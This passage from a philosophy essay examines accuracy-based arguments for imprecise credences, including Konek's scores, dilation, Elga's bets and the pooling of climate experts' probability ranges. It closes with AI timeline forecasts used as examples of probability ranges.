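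Berger and Das consider a compromise that requires only precise credences to be admissible. Konek's score violates this requirement too. The range [0.45, 0.55] has a penalty of 0.3025 − 0.1α however the coin lands, which is lower than the 0.25 penalty for a precise credence of 0.5 whenever α is above 0.525. They recommend rejecting the score, because Joyce's argument for probabilism needs precise coherent credences to be undominated.

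Part of that argument still holds. Ann, with credence 0.6 in both heads and tails, still does better by moving to 0.5 in each, and better again by moving to [0.3, 0.7], which nothing dominates if α is 0.7. More generally, replacing an incoherent member of a set with the nearest coherent one brings it closer to the truth however the coin lands, so the penalties of the best and worst members cannot rise. A dominance argument can still support using coherent members, but it now counts against precise coherent credences as well as Ann's incoherent ones.

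Konek also has to reject Joyce's argument from known chances, because Konek's score rules out in advance almost every precise credence that could match a known chance.

Learning that a coin is fair does not change any of the penalties. With α at 0.7, the score therefore favours [0.3, 0.7] over 0.5 as much for the Fair Coin as for the Mystery Coin, even though the case for ranges began with the difference between the two coins.

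Konek could reply that the score applies only to priors. Suppose every member of your prior set gives heads a credence of 0.5 on the assumption that the coin is fair. When you learn that it is fair, all the members move to 0.5 and the range shrinks to a point. This is the right answer, but Konek's score makes your new state a dominated one. He would have to say that dominance counts against priors but not against later opinions, and he would again face Carr's question about why the two should follow different rules. Pettigrew's answer, that people choosing priors have no probabilities to work with, doesn't help here, because you can tell without probabilities that one state scores worse than another in every case.

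Another option is to lower α to 1/2 when the evidence is specific. The width of the range would then depend on the evidence, but α would no longer measure how much a person cares about avoiding error.

### Scoring against chances

In *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence*, Carr compares credences with objective chances instead of truth values, which makes the width of ranges depend on the evidence rather than on a thinker's values. Suppose an event with a chance of 0.3 happens. A person who had credence 1 was closer to the truth than a person who had credence 0.3, but Alan Hájek argues that the second person's credence was, in a sense, correct.

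Like Konek, Carr looks at the best and worst members of a set, but considers them in order instead of weighting them. The best member comes first, so the set must include every chance the evidence leaves open. The worst member comes second, so the set must not extend beyond those chances. If the chance of heads could be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, the credences in heads should run from 0.2 to 0.8. If you know the coin is fair, you should have a precise credence of 0.5. The order matters because if the worst member came first, a precise credence of 0.5 would be best in both cases.

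Schoenfield's theorem does not rule out this approach, because Carr denies that a set has a single inaccuracy. Carr compares this with the distance between an apartment and a large campus, which could mean the distance to the nearest building, the furthest one or your own office.

Using chances as the target causes problems, though. If someone has already tossed a fair coin out of your sight, its chance of heads is now either 0 or 1, so the rule gives you the range [0, 1], although 0.5 still seems right. Carr deals with this by letting you use the chances at the time your evidence is most informative about. Testimony is harder to handle. If a witness who is 90 per cent reliable tells you that a mystery coin landed heads, you still can't rule out tails, so your lower credence remains 0. Carr replies that anyone who ties ranges to possible chances has this problem. Carr also doubts that rationality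 ever requires ranges.

In *Imprecise credences can increase accuracy wrt. claims about expected frequencies*, Urbaniak looks at accuracy about frequencies instead. In the example, an opponent picks at random between a coin with a 0.3 chance of heads and one with a 0.5 chance, and the thinker's set contains just those two values. The case is less like the Mystery Coin because the random choice also gives a precise thinker good reason to have credence 0.4.

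### Judgements about gambles

Konek's 2023 scores assess a person's judgements about gambles instead of using the best and worst members of the set. Each gamble pays or costs some amount in each possible world. A gamble is almost desirable if the person would accept it with any extra payment added, however small. For someone whose credence range for heads is [0.3, 0.7], these are the gambles whose expected value is not negative under any member of the set. A gamble that wins 3 on heads and loses 1 on tails qualifies, because its expected value is 0.2 even under the member with credence 0.3 in heads. An even bet of 1 on heads does not, because its expected value under that member is −0.4.

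After the coin lands, the score penalizes two types of error. A type 1 error is judging a gamble almost desirable when it loses. A type 2 error is failing to judge a gamble almost desirable when it pays. The total penalty covers every misjudged gamble, and larger losses and larger missed gains count for more.

If losses and missed gains of the same size count equally, people with precise credences expect their own judgements to score best. In another of Konek's examples, losses count for more. A person with credence 0.5 that a coin will land heads judges even bets on heads and on tails almost desirable. One of these bets will lose and the other will win, so withdrawing both judgements removes a type 1 error and adds a type 2 error of the same size. Because losses count for more, this is an improvement however the coin lands, and the precise credence is dominated.

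In this case, the newer approach yields exactly the same curve of intervals as Konek's earlier score. Let losses have weight α and missed gains weight 1 − α. His condition for an undominated set then gives a lower end with odds of k(1 − α)/α and an upper end with odds of kα/(1 − α), for some positive number k. The upper odds are therefore (α/(1 − α))² times the lower odds, as before. The newer approach gives these intervals a more intuitive basis, which is a greater concern about accepting bad gambles than about missing good ones. It does not remove the Fair Coin problem, because 0.5 is dominated whenever losses count for more than missed gains.

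Konek seeks a class of scores under which every incoherent set of judgements is dominated and each coherent set is undominated under at least one score. He presents the paper as progress towards this aim, not as a complete proof. Even the full result would be weaker than admissibility, which requires a single score under which every coherent set is undominated.

### Imprecision as indeterminacy

Ben Levinstein avoids a special score by treating an imprecise credence as an indeterminate one. If you have the range [0.3, 0.7], there is no fact about which precise credence in that range is yours. Schoenfield mentions a similar possibility, in which it can also be indeterminate what credence a person ought to have. The impossibility theorems do not apply here, because they concern scores for whole sets. Each candidate credence has its ordinary Brier score, and no rival dominates it.

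This makes ranges compatible with accuracy but gives nobody an accuracy-based reason to have one. However the coin lands, some candidates are more accurate than a precise 0.5 and others are less. So it is indeterminate whether you did better than a person with credence 0.5, whereas Konek claims that you certainly did.

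## Learning, betting and forecasting with imprecise credences

Konek's argument is about which opinions to hold, but people also need to revise their opinions and act on them. Precise credences have an advantage here because, as Carr (2019) notes, there are well-understood theories of how they should change with new evidence and influence preferences. Extending these theories to ranges of credences leads to puzzles about both learning and betting.

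### Dilation

Suppose a friend has tossed a fair coin out of your sight, and your credence in heads is 0.5. X is a proposition that is unrelated to the coin and about which you have no evidence, so your credence in X is the range [0, 1]. Your friend knows whether X is true. She tells you whether heads and X match, meaning that both are true or both are false. Whichever answer she gives, your credence in heads spreads from 0.5 to [0, 1]. Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed this effect, called dilation, in 1993, and Roger White used a similar example to object to imprecise credences in 2010.

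To see why it happens, take any member of your set and call its credence in X x. This member treats the coin and X as independent, so it gives 0.5x to "heads and X" and 0.5(1 − x) to "tails and not X". These are the two ways to match, so

P(heads | match) = 0.5x / (0.5x + 0.5(1 − x)) = x.

By the same reasoning, P(heads | no match) = 1 − x. The members' values for x run from 0 to 1, so their new credences in heads do too. A precise thinker with credence 0.5 in X would keep a credence of 0.5 in heads.

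*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) describes the worry about dilation as the worry that learning seems certain to reduce your knowledge. It describes the opposite effect, contraction, as equally strange, because the range narrows whichever answer you get, as if knowledge came from nowhere. If every member of the set updates in the standard way, dilation can still happen but contraction cannot, because each member's present credence is an average of the credences it might have later.

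White objects that you know in advance that your range for heads will become [0, 1]. If you are sure that you will rationally have that range in a minute, it seems that you should have it already. But then you would have no opinion about how a coin you know is fair will land.

Joyce replies that the news changes what your evidence supports. Before your friend spoke, your only evidence about heads was the coin's known chance. Now you also know that the coin lands heads if and only if a certain proposition is true, and you know nothing about that proposition, so the chance alone no longer determines what your credence in heads should be.

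A version in *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) makes this reply easier to accept. You toss a fair coin and a second coin of unknown bias, and wonder whether they will land the same way. The chance of this is 1/2 whatever the second coin's bias, so you start with credence 1/2. You then see the fair coin land heads. The coins now match only if the second landed heads too, so your credence spreads to [0, 1]. It would also have spread if you had seen tails. The paper presents this as a problem, since either the first credence is too precise or the second is too imprecise. But it seems natural to have no opinion about the second coin, and the mathematics is the same as in White's case.

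Your present opinions also fit your future ones better than White's objection suggests. Your credence in heads, supposing there is a match, is already [0, 1], which is what it will be if you learn that there is one. Molinari (2024), in *Deference Principles for Imprecise Credences*, argues that people who are certain to update in the standard way should follow Identity Reflection, a principle of deference to their future selves. He also defends deference more generally, assuming that you defer to people whose opinions you think would lead to better decisions than your own.

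Very cautious people may not think this about their future selves. Suppose you can bet on heads, winning $11 if you are right and losing $10 if you are wrong. If your credence in heads is 0.5, the bet has an expected value of 50 cents, so you want it. After the news, its expected value could be anything from −$10 to $11, and you will refuse it if you go by the lowest value. If you foresee this, you should be willing to pay almost 50 cents not to hear the news. Precise thinkers who maximise expected value never have a reason to pay to avoid information of this kind.

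### Dilation and Konek's score

Dilation can raise or lower the penalty on Konek's score. If we score only your credence in heads and set α to 0.7, the spread from 0.5 to [0, 1] raises the penalty from 0.25 to 0.30. But if your credence in X had been [0.3, 0.7], the news would have spread your credence in heads only to that range, and the penalty would have fallen to 0.21. At this α, any range centred on 0.5 scores better than 0.5 itself if it is narrower than [0.1, 0.9].

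Scoring heads alone also leaves out what your friend told you. Suppose we add the Brier penalties for three propositions: heads, X, and the claim that they match. Before the news, every member of the set has a penalty of 0.25 for heads, 0.25 for the match and between 0 and 1 for X. The best member's total is 0.5 and the worst is 1.5, which gives a score of 0.80. After the news, the penalty for the match is 0, while heads and X have equal penalties that range from 0 to 1. The best total is now 0 and the worst is 2, which gives a score of 0.60. So the news improves your opinions as a whole, even though it makes your opinion about heads worse.

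This partly defends dilation. But the score already ranked [0.3, 0.7] above 0.5 before your friend said anything, so it does not explain why evidence should widen a range.

The score also doesn't measure a second problem, belief inertia, in which a range fails to respond to evidence. Suppose the credence functions in your set give heads on the next toss of a mystery coin credences from 0.3 to 0.7, and each gives credence 1 to its own number being the coin's chance of heads. After 100 heads in a row, none of these credences will have changed. Another set might start with the same range but contain functions whose credences change quickly in response to evidence. If we score only the next toss, Konek's score is the same for both sets, because it depends only on the ends of the range.

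### Elga's two bets

In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga argued that credences should be precise because imprecise ones lead people to turn down a guaranteed profit. He imagines two bets on a proposition H, offered one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. You know from the start that you will be offered both, and accepting both guarantees a profit of $5.

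If your credence in H is p, the expected values in dollars are

A: 15 − 25p, and B: 25p − 10.

A is worth taking if p is below 0.6, and B is worth taking if p is above 0.4. Every value of p meets at least one of these conditions, so a precise thinker who maximises expected value never refuses both bets. For someone with the range [0.3, 0.7], the expected value of each bet ranges from −$2.50 to $7.50. Refusing either bet seems reasonable, but refusing both gives up a certain $5.

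Whether you refuse both bets depends on your decision rule, and *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) lists several for imprecise credences. One rule evaluates options by their lowest expected value, and someone who applies it to each bet separately will refuse both. Another uses the highest expected value and recommends accepting both. That is the right answer here, but the same rule can lead to a certain loss if we swap the gains and losses. A bet that wins $10 if H is true and loses $15 if it is false has a highest expected value of $2.50, as does a bet that wins $10 if H is false and loses $15 if it is true. Someone who accepts both loses $5 for certain. A third rule permits any option that has the greatest expected value under at least one credence function in the set, so you may refuse A and then refuse B.

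Planning ahead can solve the problem. Suppose you judge each option by its lowest expected value, counting the bets you already hold. If you have accepted A, accepting B guarantees you $5, so you will accept it. If you have refused A, you will refuse B and end up with nothing. Knowing this, you should accept A.

The more permissive rule must also forbid refusing both bets in sequence. Elga finds this requirement hard to justify. Once you have refused A, your possible payoffs from B are the same as those of someone who never heard of A. If that person may refuse B, it is unclear why you may not.

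Sarah Moss defends imprecise credences by comparing such cases to moral dilemmas. We don't always call it irrational when someone torn between two options acts on one view and later changes their mind, even if a consistent person would have done better. On this account, you can side with one member of your set when you refuse A and with another when you refuse B. This makes refusing both understandable, though it still costs $5.

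Konek's argument does not settle any of this, because it is about the accuracy of opinions and includes no rule for bets. We could adapt the Hurwicz criterion and rank each bet by a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected values. A person who gives the lowest value a weight of less than 0.75 would then accept both bets, and someone who gives it more than 0.75 would refuse both. But the argument does not require people to be as cautious with money as with their opinions.

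### Greenland's ice

Imprecise credences seem most useful under deep uncertainty, when the evidence is too thin to support exact probabilities. In *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009) report the lower and upper probabilities scientists gave that warming up to 2200 would start, or make inevitable, each of five major changes, including the melting of the Greenland ice sheet.

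Kriegler and colleagues interpret these numbers as betting rates. A scientist with the range [0.2, 0.6] would pay up to 20 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the change occurs, and would sell that bet for no less than 60 cents. At prices in between, the scientist would do neither. By contrast, someone who has a probability distribution over possible probabilities and maximises expected value would bet according to its average, like a person with a single precise credence.

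More than a third of the probability ranges from the scientists with the most expertise covered at least half of the scale from 0 to 1. But the ranges were still informative. Even on cautious assumptions about how to combine them, the probability that at least one of the five changes would occur was at least 0.16 for warming of 2 to 4°C above the 2000 level, and at least 0.56 for greater warming.

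Konek uses the Greenland answers to illustrate a new rule for combining ranges. He argues that existing rules produce dominated results. Suppose two people with α at 0.7 have the ranges [0.1, 0.377] and [0.4, 0.784]. One existing rule takes the smallest interval that contains both, [0.1, 0.784]. That interval has penalties of 0.276 if the proposition is true and 0.191 if it is false, while [0.256, 0.652] has penalties of 0.250 and 0.174. So both people should agree that the narrower range is better.

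Another rule averages the lower ends and the upper ends separately, which here gives about [0.25, 0.58]. This interval is also dominated, but narrowly. Its penalties are 0.292 and 0.145, while those of [0.22, 0.606] are 0.291 and 0.144. Kriegler and colleagues used averages of this kind, partly because extreme answers have little effect on them.

For people who share the same α, Konek's rule requires that the combined range be undominated according to their shared score and never score worse than the worst-scoring individual in the group. The range must therefore lie on the curve for that α, with its lower end between the group's smallest and largest lower ends. Konek regards the first requirement as non-negotiable and the second as a working hypothesis. When people have different αs, he looks for a compromise value between them.

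For Greenland, Konek worked out each scientist's α from their range, averaged the αs, and weighted the estimates equally to choose a point on the resulting curve. This gave [0.015, 0.318], which corresponds to an α of about 0.85. The temperature scenario, with warming capped at 2°C, was the mildest of three in the original study, though Konek describes it as the most extreme. The result fits the mild scenario much better, since most of the scientists put the probability of triggering the melting at 0.5 or more under the warmest scenario. Only 13 of the 43 scientists in the analysis gave ranges for Greenland.

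The example shows how strange it is to read people's values from their ranges. Konek's formula gives α = 1 to anyone whose lower probability is 0 and whose upper probability is above 0, as if that person cared only about avoiding error. In the mild scenario, the scientists gave a lower probability of 0 in 71 per cent of cases across the five changes. Kriegler and colleagues wanted them to have this option, so that they could register concern with the upper number and doubt with the lower one. A scientist who answered [0, 0.3] for mild warming and [0.4, 0.8] for severe warming would get an α of 1 for the first answer and about 0.71 for the second. A difference in the evidence for the two questions would explain this more naturally than a difference in the scientist's values.

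The pooling rule also makes it harder for Konek to answer the Fair Coin problem by saying that his score applies only to priors. He requires the combination of the scientists' ranges to be undominated, and those ranges were opinions based on years of research.

### Getting people to report their ranges

The impossibility theorems rule out a single continuous numerical score that gives everyone with imprecise credences a reason to report them honestly. Konek replies that even scoring precise forecasts requires some tailoring to the person. In his example, a person has £3, and each extra pound matters less to her than the last. Her credences in three possibilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. If she has to pay the Brier penalty in money, she does best to report 0.136, 0.243 and 0.621. An interviewer who wants her real credences has to learn about her attitude to money first. Konek suggests that interviewers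 could similarly learn about a person's attitudes before choosing a score for their imprecise credences.

*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025), a machine learning paper by Singh, Chau and Muandet, proposes another solution. The person who will use the forecast randomly picks a way to turn the range into one number, and an ordinary proper score is then applied to that number. For example, the user might draw a weight for the lower end and give the remaining weight to the upper end. If the forecaster agrees to settle their own indecision with the same weights, then reporting 0.3 and 0.7 is the only way for someone with the range [0.3, 0.7] to do best whatever weight is drawn. The theorems don't rule this out because the penalty depends on the draw as well as the outcome. Unlike Konek's argument, the method doesn't give people a reason to have a range in the first place.

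### Forecasts about AI

Forecasts about artificial intelligence are often ranges, but these ranges are not always imprecise credences. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and four colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The range is probably a spread of different people's precise estimates. The AI Futures Project usually reports its members' forecasts separately. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives separate forecast histories for members Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

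The difference matters for betting. Suppose one forecaster has credence 0.35 that the milestone will arrive in time, another has 0.65, and someone offers them Elga's bets on it. The first will accept A and the second will accept B, but a single person with the range [0.35, 0.65] might refuse both.

The source of the range also matters for Konek's pooling rule. If all six authors have the imprecise credence [0.35, 0.65], they share an α of 0.65 and the combined opinion is the same range. But if each has a precise credence, they share an α of 1/2, and the rule requires a single number somewhere between 0.35 and 0.65. So Konek's rule would not preserve a range that comes only from disagreement between precise forecasters. None of these forecasters appeals to Konek's argument, and his own application is to climate.

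The evidence here may not support exact numbers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%. One surprise does not show that precise forecasts are a mistake, since a range could also have been too low.

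Some forecasters give neither an exact number nor a range. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at "under 50%", but not far under. This could express an imprecise credence, or a precise one that he saw no point in stating exactly. His willingness to bet at different prices would be better evidence than his wording.

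The 35–65% range also leaves out the views of informed people who disagree with the group. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that faster AI research may not lead quickly to AI that beats experts at everything, because progress in other fields may depend on data that is slow to collect. He also thinks more computing power for experiments explains much of the recent acceleration. Someone unsure whether he is right might reasonably have a range that extends below 35%.
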